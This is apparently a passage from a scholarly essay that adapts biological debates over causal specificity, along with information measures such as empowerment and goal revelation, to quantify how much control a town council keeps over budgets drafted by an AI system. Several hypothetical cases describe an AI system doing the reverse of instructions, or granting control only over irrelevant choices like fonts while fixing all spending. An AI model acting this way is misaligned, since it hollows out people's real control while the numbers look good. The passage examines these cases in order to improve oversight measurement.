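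Woodward's condition INF concerns how the possible states of a cause map to the possible states of an effect. It suggests counting every possible state of the cause, usually with equal weights. For a council, this means counting every preference that anyone could hold. The resulting figure describes the procedure and doesn't depend on who currently sits on the council.

Ideals can be weighted evenly in more than one way. If all 1,024 ideals are equally likely, free instruction gives 10 bits. If the analyst instead treats every level of ambition as equally likely, from no items in their expensive form to all ten, and then treats the budgets within each level as equally likely, free instruction gives 8.4 bits. The figure is lower because the cheapest budget and the most expensive one each get a weight of 1/11. The voting rules give no reason to prefer either assumption.

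INF also counts some very odd possibilities. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, gives the example of tRNA, the adaptor molecules that match each three-letter word of the genetic code to a building block of protein. In principle, someone could make any protein from the same genetic message by swapping the tRNAs after each step of assembly. By INF, tRNA would then be as specific as the message, although no cell works like this. Similarly, INF gives a council majority that wants the library budget to be a prime number the same weight as one that wants longer opening hours.

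Another proposal, which Griffiths and colleagues label SAD, counts only the variation that actually occurs in some population, weighted by how often it occurs. It draws on the philosopher Kenneth Waters, who singles out causes whose actual differences account for actual differences in the effect. For a council, the distribution would come from the preferences that the town's majorities have held. This is the natural choice for measuring how much the town's changes of mind have mattered.

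The weakness of using the actual distribution is that a cause that never varies scores zero, however much depends on it. Weber points to reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Differences in genetic messages explain nothing within a population of these cells, yet biologists describe the messages' role in the same terms as in any other cell. A town whose voters have wanted the same budget for thirty years is similar. Its preference has 0 bits of specificity even if the council writes every line of the budget, and would also have 0 bits under a veto. If AI-written news persuaded a divided town to agree on everything, the council's score would fall to zero without any change in its powers.

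Short records can also make control look smaller than it is. Twenty observed preferences can't have more than log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of entropy, even if no two are alike. A council with perfect control over all ten items would therefore appear to have less than half of its 10 bits of control.

Weber proposes a middle course, labelled REL, which counts a relevant range of possibilities whether or not they have occurred. For biology, he limits the range to "biologically normal" interventions, meaning changes that natural processes such as mutation could also produce and that the organism can survive. Changing a gene's sequence usually meets these conditions, but swapping tRNAs at every step does not.

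He bases his argument on the observation that people don't take all counterfactuals equally seriously. He borrows an example from Hitchcock and Knobe about a student who has failed a test. She would have avoided the bad mark if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had not stayed up drinking the night before. Only the drinking is worth thinking about, because she could change it.

A comparable rule for preferences would admit any wish that an election, an argument or new facts could plausibly produce, and that would still leave the council able to do its work. It would exclude the prime-number majority but include a majority that wants to close the library, even if the town has never had such a majority. This seems the best of the three choices for asking whether people could still change course, since that question concerns wishes they might come to have. But someone has to draw the boundary,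 and the biological debate shows how much the answer can depend on where they draw it.

### The DSCAM dispute

Many genes contain segments that a cell can combine in different ways. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, cuts out some segments and joins the rest, a process called splicing. The fruit-fly gene DSCAM, which makes a surface protein found mainly in nerve cells, is an extreme case with 38,016 splice variants. If all of them are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits.

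Griffiths and colleagues compare this with the specificity of DNA among the nerve cells of a single fly's brain. Those cells all have the same DNA, so DNA's specificity is 0 bits and splicing is much more specific. The difference is smaller in other populations. Humans have two related genes with three variants each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. A family of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 variants each gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA.

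Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that these figures count only actual variation, and that the relevant variation in DNA is far larger. He takes a protein of average size, with 333 building blocks, and allows substitutions at any two places. There are 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of places and 20 possible building blocks at each, so the number of possible proteins is

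(333 × 332 / 2) × 20² ≈ 22 million

which is about 24.4 bits. Such changes could arise within a few generations. DNA now beats the 15.2 bits for splicing, and the verdict is reversed.

The reversal requires splicing to stay at 15.2 bits when the range widens. Griffiths and colleagues argue that it would not, because the splicing machinery also changes over evolutionary time. Weber replies that the machinery cuts RNA only at certain signal sequences. If someone altered the enzymes to recognize other signals but left the RNA unchanged, the RNA would contain few or none of those signals, and splicing would stop.

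He also objects that the original figures for actual variation were calculated as if all splice variants were equally frequent, because data on their real frequencies were lacking. If some variants are much more common than others, the true figure is below 15.2 bits. The same objection applies to his own figure of 24.4 bits, which he calculated as if 22 million double substitutions were equally likely. If, for illustration, one copy of the gene in a million had undergone such a double change and the rest were unaltered, DNA would have less than 0.0001 bits. Weber's criterion supplies the range of a distribution but not the weights within it.

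Both sides accept that a fair comparison must apply one standard of relevance to every cause. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* includes the same requirement, which matters just as much when comparing people with AI systems. An auditor might count every budget the AI system could write, which gives the system 10 bits, but only the votes the council has cast, which gives the council 0 bits if it has always approved. This comparison is unfair because it measures the system by what it could do and the council by what it has done.

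Using the actual record for both parties can understate the AI system's influence. If the system has written the same budget every year, its draft has 0 bits, even though it determines every line that the town adopts. To find out how much the budget depends on the system, the auditor would need to consider what else the system might have written.

The range of preferences also depends on the timescale. Weber reads Griffiths and colleagues as saying that a criterion of relevance is incomplete without a timescale, because evolution can produce variation that no single lifetime could. A town's preferences may change little from one budget to the next but a great deal over twenty years. A veto that gives few bits of control over next year's budget might therefore give many more if the analyst counts everything a later generation of councillors could want.

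### When almost everyone wants the same thing

The weights can matter even more than the range. Suppose one budget is the council's ideal with a probability of 99%, and the other 1,023 budgets share the remaining 1% equally. The council writes every item, and the AI system carries out its instructions perfectly. The specificity of the council's preference is

h(0.99) + 0.01 × log₂ 1,023 ≈ 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 bits

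In a neighbouring town, the council can only accept or reject a single draft, but its possible preferences are evenly split between the two, so it has 1 bit of control. By these figures, the council with the veto has more than five times as much control as the council that can have any budget it likes. The comparison is misleading because the figures reflect both the councils' powers and how varied their preferences are.

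This reversal can't happen under one common distribution if steering is noiseless and a council's ideal determines its vote. Each ideal then leads to a different budget under steering, so the outcome has the full entropy of the ideal, H(C). Under a veto, the ideal still determines the result, but many ideals lead to the same one. Grouping ideals together can't raise entropy, so the veto has at most H(C) bits. The two are equal only if at most two ideals have nonzero probability and the vote separates them.

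Both conditions are necessary. If the AI system follows the council's instructions only one time in ten and otherwise picks one of the 1,024 budgets at random, free instruction gives 0.54 bits when the ideals are equally likely, which is less than an evenly split veto would give.

The condition about votes is less obvious. Suppose every majority the town could elect has the same ideal budget, but half of these majorities prefer the AI system's draft to last year's budget and half do not. If the council steers, it always gets the shared ideal, so its preference has 0 bits. If it can only veto, the result depends on which kind of majority is in power, so its preference has 1 bit. Yet every majority would rather steer. Both bit counts are still correct, because they measure how much the result varies with the preference, and these majorities differ only in how they rank the draft against last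 year's budget, which is irrelevant when the council steers.

Changing the distribution can also reverse the order of two vetoes. The table compares free instruction with two councils that each vote once on the draft. A tolerant council approves the draft under 512 of the 1,024 ideals, including the one that matches the draft. A strict council approves the draft only if it is exactly the budget the council wants. In the right-hand column, the ideal that matches the draft has 99% of the weight.

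| Arrangement | All ideals equally likely | 99% of the weight on one ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Free instruction | 10 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Veto, tolerant council | 1 bit | 0.05 bits |
| Veto, strict council | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

With equal weights, the tolerant council has about ninety times as many bits as the strict one, which rejects almost everything. The strict council has more bits when the weights are peaked, because it rejects the draft whenever its ideal is unusual, while the tolerant council still approves the draft for half of the unusual ideals.

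### Dividing by the entropy of the preference

Dividing the specificity by H(C), the entropy of the preference, is one way to remove the effect of how much preferences vary. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the preference that learning the outcome removes. Noiseless steering scores 100% under any preference distribution with nonzero entropy, so the town that agrees about almost everything no longer looks powerless.

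The shares for a veto still depend heavily on the assumed preferences. For the strict council, the share is about 0.1% when the ideals are equally likely and about 45% when the budget in the draft has 99% of the probability. Under this peaked distribution, there are 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the council's ideal. A vote on the usual ideal resolves the 0.08 bits that concern whether the council has that ideal, but not the 0.10 bits that concern which unusual ideal it has otherwise.

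The share also depends on the draft. If the AI system proposes one of the 1,023 unusual budgets instead, the strict council rejects it almost every time and the share falls back to about 0.1%. The 45% figure therefore describes one draft in one population, and nobody could apply it to next year's vote without knowing both.

Dividing by the entropy doesn't solve the problem of how finely to describe budgets either. With ten two-way items and equal weights, an evenly split veto has a share of 10%. With twenty items, the share falls to 5%, although the council has the same vote on the same document. If everyone is certain to want the same thing, the entropy is zero and the share is undefined.

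The percentage is useful beside the number of bits because two councils with the same 0.18 bits can be in different situations. A council with a percentage of 100% gets whatever it wants but rarely wants anything different. If the percentage is 2%, the council's wishes vary but mostly make no difference to the decision.

### Channel capacity

A more radical remedy is to stop choosing the weights and use channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce. Communication engineers use it to describe how much a line can carry, regardless of what people send over it. For the council, it is the specificity of the preference under the most favourable weights, which is 1 bit for a vote on a single known draft and 10 bits for free instruction. Some AI researchers call the same maximum empowerment and use it as a goal for artificial agents.

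Capacity restores the expected order, with the dial (DNA) above the switch (polymerase). Under the most favourable weights, polymerase has 1 bit, and DNA has 2 bits if polymerase is always present. But capacity optimises the weights on only one cause, so the result still depends on the weights assumed for the others. If polymerase is present only half the time, DNA's capacity is 1 bit. Likewise, a drafter whose work is approved 90% of the time, regardless of its content, has a capacity of 9.0 bits, because the drafter can't convey any information when the approver says no.

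Ignoring actual preferences is sometimes right. Theorists of voting power distinguish a priori power, which depends only on the rules, from the influence people actually have, which also depends on alliances, arguments and friendships. *Voting Power* concedes that a priori power may help little in predicting a particular vote, but defends it as a way to compare the roles that rules assign and to see who gains and loses when the rules change. A town choosing between an approval procedure and an instruction procedure has the same reason to look at capacity, since the procedure may outlast the current council by decades.

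The drawback of capacity is that it counts preferences nobody holds. Suppose 1,023 of the 1,024 ideals lead to approval, and the remaining one, which leads to a veto, belongs to a group with no chance of winning an election. The capacity of the veto is 1 bit, because the most favourable weights put half the probability on that group. Without that preference in the range, the capacity is zero. Capacity therefore removes the need to choose weights, but it depends just as much on which preferences are included, and a single far-fetched one can raise the measured value of a veto from zero to its maximum of 1 bit.

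Capacity can also overstate a veto's specificity because it allows a different distribution of preferences for each draft. On the circle of budgets with an approval rate of 0.9, any given draft has some distribution that splits evenly between approving and rejecting it, so each draft taken alone has a capacity of 1 bit. But over a long series of random drafts, the distribution has to stay the same. Whatever it is, the average approval rate is 0.9, and the average specificity for a known draft can't exceed h(0.9), or 0.47 bits. This lower limit is more realistic for a council that votes on many different drafts.

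### Preferences in a group

Council members' wishes on different budget items are usually related, and asking about each item separately can miss this. Suppose that, for each of ten items, half of the majorities the town might elect want the expensive form and half want the cheap one. If views on the items are independent, free instruction gives 10 bits. But if the town has two parties, one wanting the expensive form of everything and the other the cheap form, only two ideals are possible. Free instruction then gives 1 bit, and so does a veto if one party would pass the draft and the other would reject it.

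Most politics lies in between. If a majority follows its party's line on each item nine times in ten, independently across items, free instruction gives 5.7 bits. A survey of each item separately would show an even split on all ten items in all three towns, so the calculation needs the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each complete combination of wishes.

How much control one member has also depends on the correlation between members. In *Voting power*, Diskin and Koppel (2010) criticise standard measures of voting power for assuming that all coalitions are equally probable, and use information theory to allow for dependence between voters. They distinguish two kinds of voting power. "Control" is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains when everyone else has voted. "Informativeness" is the average amount by which uncertainty about the outcome falls when only this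 voter has voted.

A worked example with three members and majority voting shows how far these can diverge. Each member votes yes half the time. In the middle row, one shared coin toss decides all three votes half the time, and the members vote independently the rest of the time. The last column gives the specificity when an experimenter sets one member's preference by a separate coin toss and leaves the other two alone.

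| How the members' votes are related | Control | Informativeness | One member's preference set by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Shared coin half the time | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Always identical | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the members' preferences become more alike, each vote predicts the outcome better but has less effect on it. When all three members always agree, one vote predicts the result perfectly, but the other two would carry the motion without it. Informativeness is calculated from observed votes, so it is confounded by the preferences the members share. Intervening on a single vote removes this confounding, and the resulting measure falls as the member's control falls.

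In the bottom row, the members' separate figures add up to zero, but the group as a whole has 1 bit of control, since changing all three preferences together changes the outcome. In the top row, the three figures for control add up to 1.5 bits, although a yes-or-no outcome has only 1. Adding up the members' control therefore doesn't give the group's control over an AI system's drafts. Measuring that requires intervening on the group's joint preference.

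*Straffin meets Condorcet* lists preferences, strategies and information as things that can produce the correlation. Information is especially relevant to AI-prepared decisions, because if all three members of a committee read the same AI-written summary, they may vote alike even though their values differ. Changing one member's values would then have little effect on the outcome, and the committee's records would show unusually frequent agreement.

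### What to state with the number

Anyone who reports that a council has 0.47 bits of control should first say whose preference the analyst varied, one member's or the whole group's, and over what range and timescale. They should then explain the weights, stating which units were weighted equally if the weights are equal, or the period and number of observations if the weights come from records. If the figure is a channel capacity, they should also describe the distribution that achieves it, so that readers can judge whether any real council could resemble it.

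The report should also state how finely it distinguishes one budget from another, what the fallback is, and whether the draft stays fixed, varies at random or responds to what the council wants. It should also say whether the figure is a specificity or the causal information gain of Simoes and colleagues, since the two use different baselines.

It helps to give the figure for free instruction under the same assumptions, and to repeat both figures under at least one other plausible distribution. For the tolerant council, a full statement might read: "The council votes once on a fixed draft, with last year's budget as the fallback. Its preference has 1 bit of influence if all 1,024 ideals are equally likely, and 0.05 bits if 99% of the weight is on the drafted budget. Free instruction would give 10 bits and 0.18 bits respectively." An analyst who picks the distribution after seeing the results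 could make the same veto look twenty times stronger or weaker, so the analyst should record the choice before starting the calculation.

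## Do other measures of causal strength separate a switch from a dial better?

Developmental biologists draw a distinction much like the one between a veto and steering. A permissive cause allows a process to go ahead, while an instructive cause shapes its result. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, quotes the biologist Scott Gilbert, who explains the difference using his own textbook. Reviewers can persuade him to change what a chapter contains, so they are instructive. The publisher and the printer are permissive, because the book could not appear without them but they don't alter its content. Similarly, an official who signs every draft from an AI system is a permissive cause, while one whose comments change the draft is an instructive cause.

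Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. If they differ only in specificity, mutual information under intervention already captures the distinction. Philosophers Brett Calcott and Pierrick Bourrat disagree about whether it does, and their exchange produced further measures that can be applied to approval.

### What a yes leads to

In 1924 the embryologists Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and produced an embryo with two heads. Later experiments showed that the surrounding tissue already had the capacity to build a head and that the cluster only triggered it, rather than instructing the tissue as biologists had first supposed. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that a permissive cause like this cluster not only has few bits but also switches reliably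 between complicated outcomes, and that the instructive cause explains why such a simple switch can do so.

He tests the idea on a simulated box in which a ball falls through rows of pins into one of four buckets. The ball starts from one of two slots, which stand for the triggering signal, and the pins stand for the genes. In one layout of the pins, each slot leads to a single bucket. In another, each slot leads to two buckets of its own with equal probability. The slots have a specificity of 1 bit in both layouts, although only the first layout makes them a reliable switch. Calcott therefore adds a condition he calls precision:

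I(Ĉ;E) = H(E)

This means that knowing the cause removes all uncertainty about the effect. The first layout meets the condition, with 1 bit on each side. The second doesn't, because its buckets have 2 bits of entropy.

Calcott also proposes a different way to compare two causes of one effect. The usual method, which he calls competitive, compares how many bits each cause carries about the effect. Across the 3.3 million layouts he simulated, the pins carry roughly 0.26 bits about the bucket and the slots carry 0.67. His alternative, the hierarchical method, measures how one cause changes the relationship between the other cause and the effect. The layouts produce 5,683 different relationships between slot and bucket, and the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for which one holds.

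An AI system's draft resembles the pins because it determines what a yes vote leads to before anyone votes. In the earlier case, an official approves or rejects drafts chosen at random from 1,024, without regard to their content. In a competitive comparison, the drafter has 9.0 bits at an approval rate of 0.9, 5 bits at 0.5 and 1 bit at 0.1. In a hierarchical comparison, the drafter has 10 bits at every approval rate, because each draft creates its own relationship between the vote and the budget.

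The two methods differ even more if the system also writes the fallback at random. The system then chooses among 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs of texts, so it has 20 bits of specificity for what the vote does, twice the entropy of the budget. Averaged over the pairs, the vote carries 0 bits about the budget, because a yes and a no both lead to a random budget. But if a fair coin sets the vote and the onlooker knows both texts, the vote carries almost exactly 1 bit.

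### Wishes that lead to the same result

Bourrat objects that Calcott overlooked part of Woodward's account, which describes two kinds of specificity. One is the range of influence, which Woodward labels INF and mutual information measures. The other is one-to-one specificity, the degree to which each cause has a single effect and each effect a single cause. Smoking and lung cancer lack it, because smoking has many effects and lung cancer has many causes. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, applies the idea to the values of a cause and an effect, and measures it by

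VI(Ĉ;E) = H(Ĉ|E) + H(E|Ĉ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the cause that remains when one knows the effect. The second, which is already part of the specificity formula, is the uncertainty about the effect that remains when one knows the cause. Both are zero only if the values match one to one. Calcott's precision is the condition that the second term is zero.

For a council's preference, the first term distinguishes a veto from steering. Take 1,024 equally likely preferences and one fixed draft that half of them accept. The preference determines the vote, so H(E|Ĉ) is zero. But the budget shows only which half the preference belongs to, leaving 512 candidates, or 9 bits of uncertainty. The variation of information is 9 bits for the veto and 0 for perfect steering. Precision can't separate the two, because H(E|Ĉ) is zero for both.

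Bourrat's example of two strains of bacteria shows what the extra term measures in practice. One strain has four versions of a gene, two that make it resistant to an antibiotic and two that don't. The other has one version of each kind. The gene has 1 bit of influence over resistance in both strains, but replacing one version with another at random changes whether the bacteria are resistant two times in three in the first strain and every time in the second. The same test works for councils, where replacing one preference with another always changes the budget under perfect steering. Under a veto, it does so about half the time at an approval rate of 0.5, 18% of the time at 0.9 and 2% of the time at 0.99.

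The figure of 9 bits depends on how finely the analyst describes preferences. If the analyst distinguished only "prefers the draft" from "prefers last year's budget", the veto would be one-to-one and its variation of information would be zero. Some philosophers recommend merging values like this whenever it loses no mutual information, but Bourrat argues that the level of detail has to suit the whole class of cases under comparison. An analyst comparing a veto with steering should therefore use the same 1,024 preferences for both.

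Irrelevant detail causes the opposite problem. Suppose a majority can hold each ideal for any of four equally likely reasons that don't affect the budget. Perfect steering then has a variation of information of 2 bits, although every majority gets exactly the budget it wants. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott makes the related point that different DNA sequences can have the same result. This redundancy is important for evolution, so low one-to-one specificity need not be a defect.

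Noise can also make free instruction score worse than the veto on the variation of information. If the AI system misreads each of ten instructions one time in ten, free instruction still has 5.3 bits of influence. But each of the measure's two terms is 4.7 bits, and their total of 9.4 is worse than the veto's 9. When Bourrat compares causes with different entropies, he divides the variation of information by the joint entropy H(Ĉ,E), the uncertainty about cause and effect together. On this scale, where 0 is ideal, the noisy instruction scores 0.64 and the veto 0.9, so free instruction again ranks ahead of the veto, as expected.

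Calcott points out that one minus Bourrat's normalised value is simply

I(Ĉ;E) / H(Ĉ,E)

which is mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. Bourrat, in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, replies that he had already stated how the two measures are related, and that Calcott's version is more elegant but clarifies nothing. In a noiseless system, the joint entropy equals H(Ĉ), so the ratio is the percentage already obtained by dividing specificity by the entropy of the preference.

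### Who is right about approver and drafter?

Bourrat uses both kinds of specificity to define a permissive cause without any hierarchy. A permissive cause has fewer bits and is less one-to-one than the other causes of the same effect. On a radio with eight stations, neither the switch nor the dial counts as permissive, because the dial has more bits but is slightly less one-to-one. With ten or more stations, the dial has more bits and is more one-to-one, so the switch counts as permissive.

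The criterion works well for an official who approves nine drafts in ten without regard to content. It classes the approver as permissive (0.47 bits, with a normalised variation of information of 0.95) and the drafter as instructive (9.0 bits, with a value of 0.14). But if the official approves only one draft in ten, the drafter still has more bits (1.0 against 0.47) but is less one-to-one, with a higher variation of information (0.90 against 0.68). The criterion gives no verdict at approval rates below about 26%, except extremely low ones, even though the AI system writes every word that takes effect.

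Bourrat also likens permissive causes to background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes to triggers, such as striking it. Calcott objects that the signal in Spemann and Mangold's experiment was a trigger yet was permissive. The official's signature is likewise a trigger, because it is the last step before the budget takes effect, but the budget's content comes from the draft.

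A draft can also make the vote a less reliable switch. If the draft promises only to "improve the library", and officials later toss a coin to decide between longer hours and a new roof, a yes vote no longer determines the budget. Calcott rejects the radio as a model of permissive causes partly because its switch is always reliable. Bourrat replies that a second dial could make the radio unreliable in the same way, and he doubts that Calcott's box is any closer to real biology.

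Bourrat is right that precision is one component of one-to-one specificity, and an auditor needs his first term to tell a veto from steering when the cause is the council's preference. Calcott's hierarchical method is better for the vote and the draft, because the draft comes first and changes what the vote does. Bourrat accepts that holding one cause fixed while studying another can be informative, so an auditor can use both approaches.

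### Perfect control and reach

Perfect control requires that each setting of the cause always produce the same effect, and that every possible effect be produced by some setting. The first requirement is Calcott's precision, and the second corresponds to the condition in Woodward's INF that separates the switch from the dial.

A veto on one known draft can meet the first requirement but fails the second, because the council can reach only two of the 1,025 possible results: the draft and last year's budget. Free instruction meets both if the council can also ask to keep last year's budget.

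Variation of information doesn't measure this reach. If the council could have only two preferences and voted differently for each, the veto would score a perfect 0. A council that steers among 1,024 budgets would also score 0. Bourrat therefore recommends using variation of information together with mutual information, which is 1 bit for the veto and 10 bits for steering.

Weber asked which kind of specificity matters, meaning which range of variation biologists should count. The same question applies to reach, because "each possible effect" might include budgets that would bankrupt the town, and a council loses little if it can't reach those. It also applies to Bourrat's two kinds of specificity. Range of influence matters most to someone who wants to know how many different futures people can bring about, while one-to-one specificity matters more to a minority that wants to know whether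 the procedure would treat its wishes differently from everyone else's.

### Cutting the link

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, measure the link between a cause and an effect by cutting it, as one would cut a wire between two devices. They then feed the receiving end random values that occur as often as the cause's values normally do. The strength of the link is the relative entropy between the original system and the cut one, which is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the original system's behavior using the cut system's probabilities. In their vaccine example, cutting the link between wanting a vaccination and getting one means giving out the same number of vaccinations at random.

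For the council, cutting the link means a randomly drawn preference determines the vote. If the draft doesn't depend on what the council wants, the strength of the link equals the mutual information given the draft. At an approval rate of 0.9 on the circle of budgets, this is again 0.47 bits.

The result changes when the draft and the preference vary together. Suppose the council is equally likely to want a roads budget or a library budget, the AI system always drafts the kind the council wants, and the council would reject the other kind. The council then approves every draft. For someone who knows the draft, learning the preference adds 0 bits of information about the vote, because the draft already reveals the preference. But if the link from the preference to the vote were cut, the council would reject half the drafts, so the link has a strength of 1 bit.

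The council in the earlier example about tax receipts also approved every draft, but it would have approved either kind of draft. Cutting its link changes nothing, so the strength is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes an unused veto that constrains the result from one that doesn't. Neither the approval rate nor the mutual information given the draft can do this from observed votes. An auditor would still need to find out how the council would have voted on drafts it never saw.

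### What averages hide

A cause can change an outcome greatly when it occurs and still have almost no mutual information with that outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, but so few people win that the mutual information between the lottery's result and spending is close to 0 bits.

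Rare rejections work the same way, as the earlier approval rate of 0.99 showed. At a rate of 0.9, a rejection carries log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, about what the council wants, and an approval carries log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits

Only one vote in ten is a rejection, but rejections account for about 70% of the information.

Schamberg and colleagues note that equivalent definitions of mutual information give different figures for individual values. The 3.3 bits measure how much a rejection changes the probabilities of the council's possible preferences. An analyst could instead measure how much learning the council's preference reduces uncertainty about the budget. This is 0.47 bits for every preference, including those that lead to rejection, because each one makes the budget certain. Both methods average 0.47 bits, so anyone who reports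 the value of a single veto should state which one they used.

None of these figures measures what is at stake. The average causal effect, a standard measure, compares the average outcome under two settings of a cause and keeps the original units. If the draft budget would spend £12 million and rejecting it would keep last year's budget of £10 million, replacing a majority that approves with one that rejects lowers spending by £2 million, however rare rejections are. But this measure can miss steering. If a council moves £2 million from roads to libraries, the measured effect on total spending is zero.

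### Which measures agree

The table applies the main measures to 1,024 equally likely preferences. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Measure | Veto, half of preferences approve | Free instruction, no errors | Free instruction, each item misread one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 10 bits | 5.3 bits |
| Uncertainty left about the budget, H(E\|Ĉ) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4.7 bits |
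| Uncertainty left about the preference, H(Ĉ\|E) | 9 bits | 0 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Variation of information | 9 bits | 0 bits | 9.4 bits |
| Normalised variation of information | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 |

When the preference fully determines the budget, the variation of information is H(Ĉ) − I(Ĉ;E). Mutual information and both the normalised and unnormalised variation of information must then rank a veto and steering in the same order, given the same assumed preferences. Precision ranks them equally. With noise, the unnormalised variation of information can rank the veto above steering, so it is a poor choice for a single headline figure.

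The two conditional entropies are most useful when reported separately. In the earlier table of small cases, the council with too few options and the council whose results depended on a coin toss both have 1 bit of specificity, 1 bit of variation of information and a normalised variation of information of 0.5. But the first council has 1 bit of uncertainty left about the preference and none about the budget, while the second has the reverse, so the separate figures show which remedy each town needs.

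## Can outcomes track preferences without people getting what they want?

Suppose the council states its wishes on all ten items and the AI system always does the reverse. If the council asks for a new bridge, the town repairs the old one, and if it wants the library open on Sundays, the library stays closed. Each of the 1,024 ideals still leads to a different budget, so the council's preference has 10 bits of specificity and the variation of information is 0, both the same as under perfect steering. Yet every possible majority gets the budget that differs most from the one it wanted.

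Mutual information between preferences and results can be high even when people don't get what they want, because it depends on whether different preferences lead to different results, but not on which result follows which preference. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines this gap by comparing three quantities, only one of which depends on whether people reach their goals.

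### Empowerment, goal revelation and individual power

Empowerment is the channel capacity from what someone does to what happens afterwards. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and no goals appear in its definition. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate it over a fixed number of steps and let the person react to events along the way:

empowerment = max I(A → E)

A stands for the person's actions and E for the course of events. The maximum covers every way the person could behave, including ways that serve no purpose.

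Goal revelation is the mutual information I(G;E) between a person's goal G and the course of events E. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. In the model, the goal is drawn from a fixed probability distribution and the AI system has no access to it, so nothing else links the goal to events. Goal revelation therefore equals the causal specificity of a preference when the effect is the whole course of events, so any weakness in goal revelation is also a weakness in the bit counts for the council.

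Individual power starts from attainment, the probability that a person who pursues a goal reaches it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, imagine the person pursuing each of many possible goals in turn and combine the attainments a₁, a₂ and so on:

individual power = log₂(a₁^ζ + a₂^ζ + …)

Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. If ζ is 1, two certain goals and four goals with even odds both give 1 bit. If ζ is 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the two certain goals still give 1 bit but the four uncertain ones give 0. The full version also gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach, but the council examples leave out this adjustment.

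### Why the quantities come in a fixed order

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

B ≤ I(G;E) ≤ I(A → E) ≤ empowerment

where B is a floor calculated from individual power, and I(A → E) is the information about events that the person's actual behaviour carries. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, carried out the derivations under one author's direction, but the proofs are short and rest on standard theorems.

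The last inequality is the simplest. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

The middle inequality holds because a goal affects events only through what the person does. This resembles the data-processing inequality, but that theorem doesn't apply directly when people react to events. For example, a coin toss might decide the town's budget, and the council might then announce whether it is pleased. The council's goal has no effect on the budget, but anyone who knows both the budget and the announcement can work out which budget the council wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which the arrow denotes. At each step, it counts only what the person's actions so far reveal about the next event, given everything that has already happened, so it excludes an announcement made after the budget is set.

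Actions can also carry information unrelated to a goal. If the council doesn't mind what colour the library door is and tosses a coin to choose, the choice adds 1 bit to I(A → E) and nothing to goal revelation. When people pursue their goals without such randomness, the two quantities are equal.

The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can be if the observer usually guesses correctly. Take N equally likely goals, no two of which can both come true. An observer who sees that one of them has come true can guess that the person was pursuing it. If people reach their goals with an average probability of a, the guess is right at least that often. Goal revelation is then at least

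B = log₂ N − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(N − 1)

provided that a is at least 1/N, the rate for random guessing. Below that rate, the floor is zero. This formula is for a ζ of 1, and higher values lower the floor.

The council whose AI system misreads each item one time in ten gets its whole ideal budget 35% of the time. The floor is therefore 2.6 bits, well below the 5.3 bits of goal revelation. Empowerment is also 5.3 bits if the council's only options are the 1,024 instructions. Individual power is still higher, at 8.5 bits with a ζ of 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power at a ζ of 1 is never below empowerment if a fully rational person makes a single choice and every outcome is a possible goal. Bits of individual power are therefore not comparable to bits of specificity, and only the floor puts attainment on the same scale as specificity.

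### Influence over things nobody wants

Empowerment can be large while goal revelation is zero. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board of seven switches that has no bearing on any of the four goals. An AI system can make either the switches or the doors respond, but not both.

If the switches respond, the person can flip any one of them or do nothing at each step, which gives eight choices per step, or 9 bits over three steps. If the doors respond, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter any, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or 3.7 bits.

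| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Four doors | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

When only the switches respond, trying a door does nothing, whichever room the person wants. An AI system that maximised empowerment would still choose the switches, and their advantage would grow without limit as more switches or steps were added. An AI system could do the same to a council by fixing every spending line and letting the council choose the fonts, the chart styles and the order of the chapters. Twenty such yes/no choices would give the council 20 bits of empowerment, twice as many as choosing the form of all ten budget items, but no influence over spending.

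A supporter of empowerment could reply that the switches are worthless only because the four chosen goals ignore them, and that an AI system that doesn't know what people want shouldn't assume nobody cares about the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that all figures involving goals depend on which goals are in the set. But their example refutes the general claim that maximising empowerment preserves people's ability to reach their goals, because the people in it have four goals they can no longer reach.

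### Responding the wrong way

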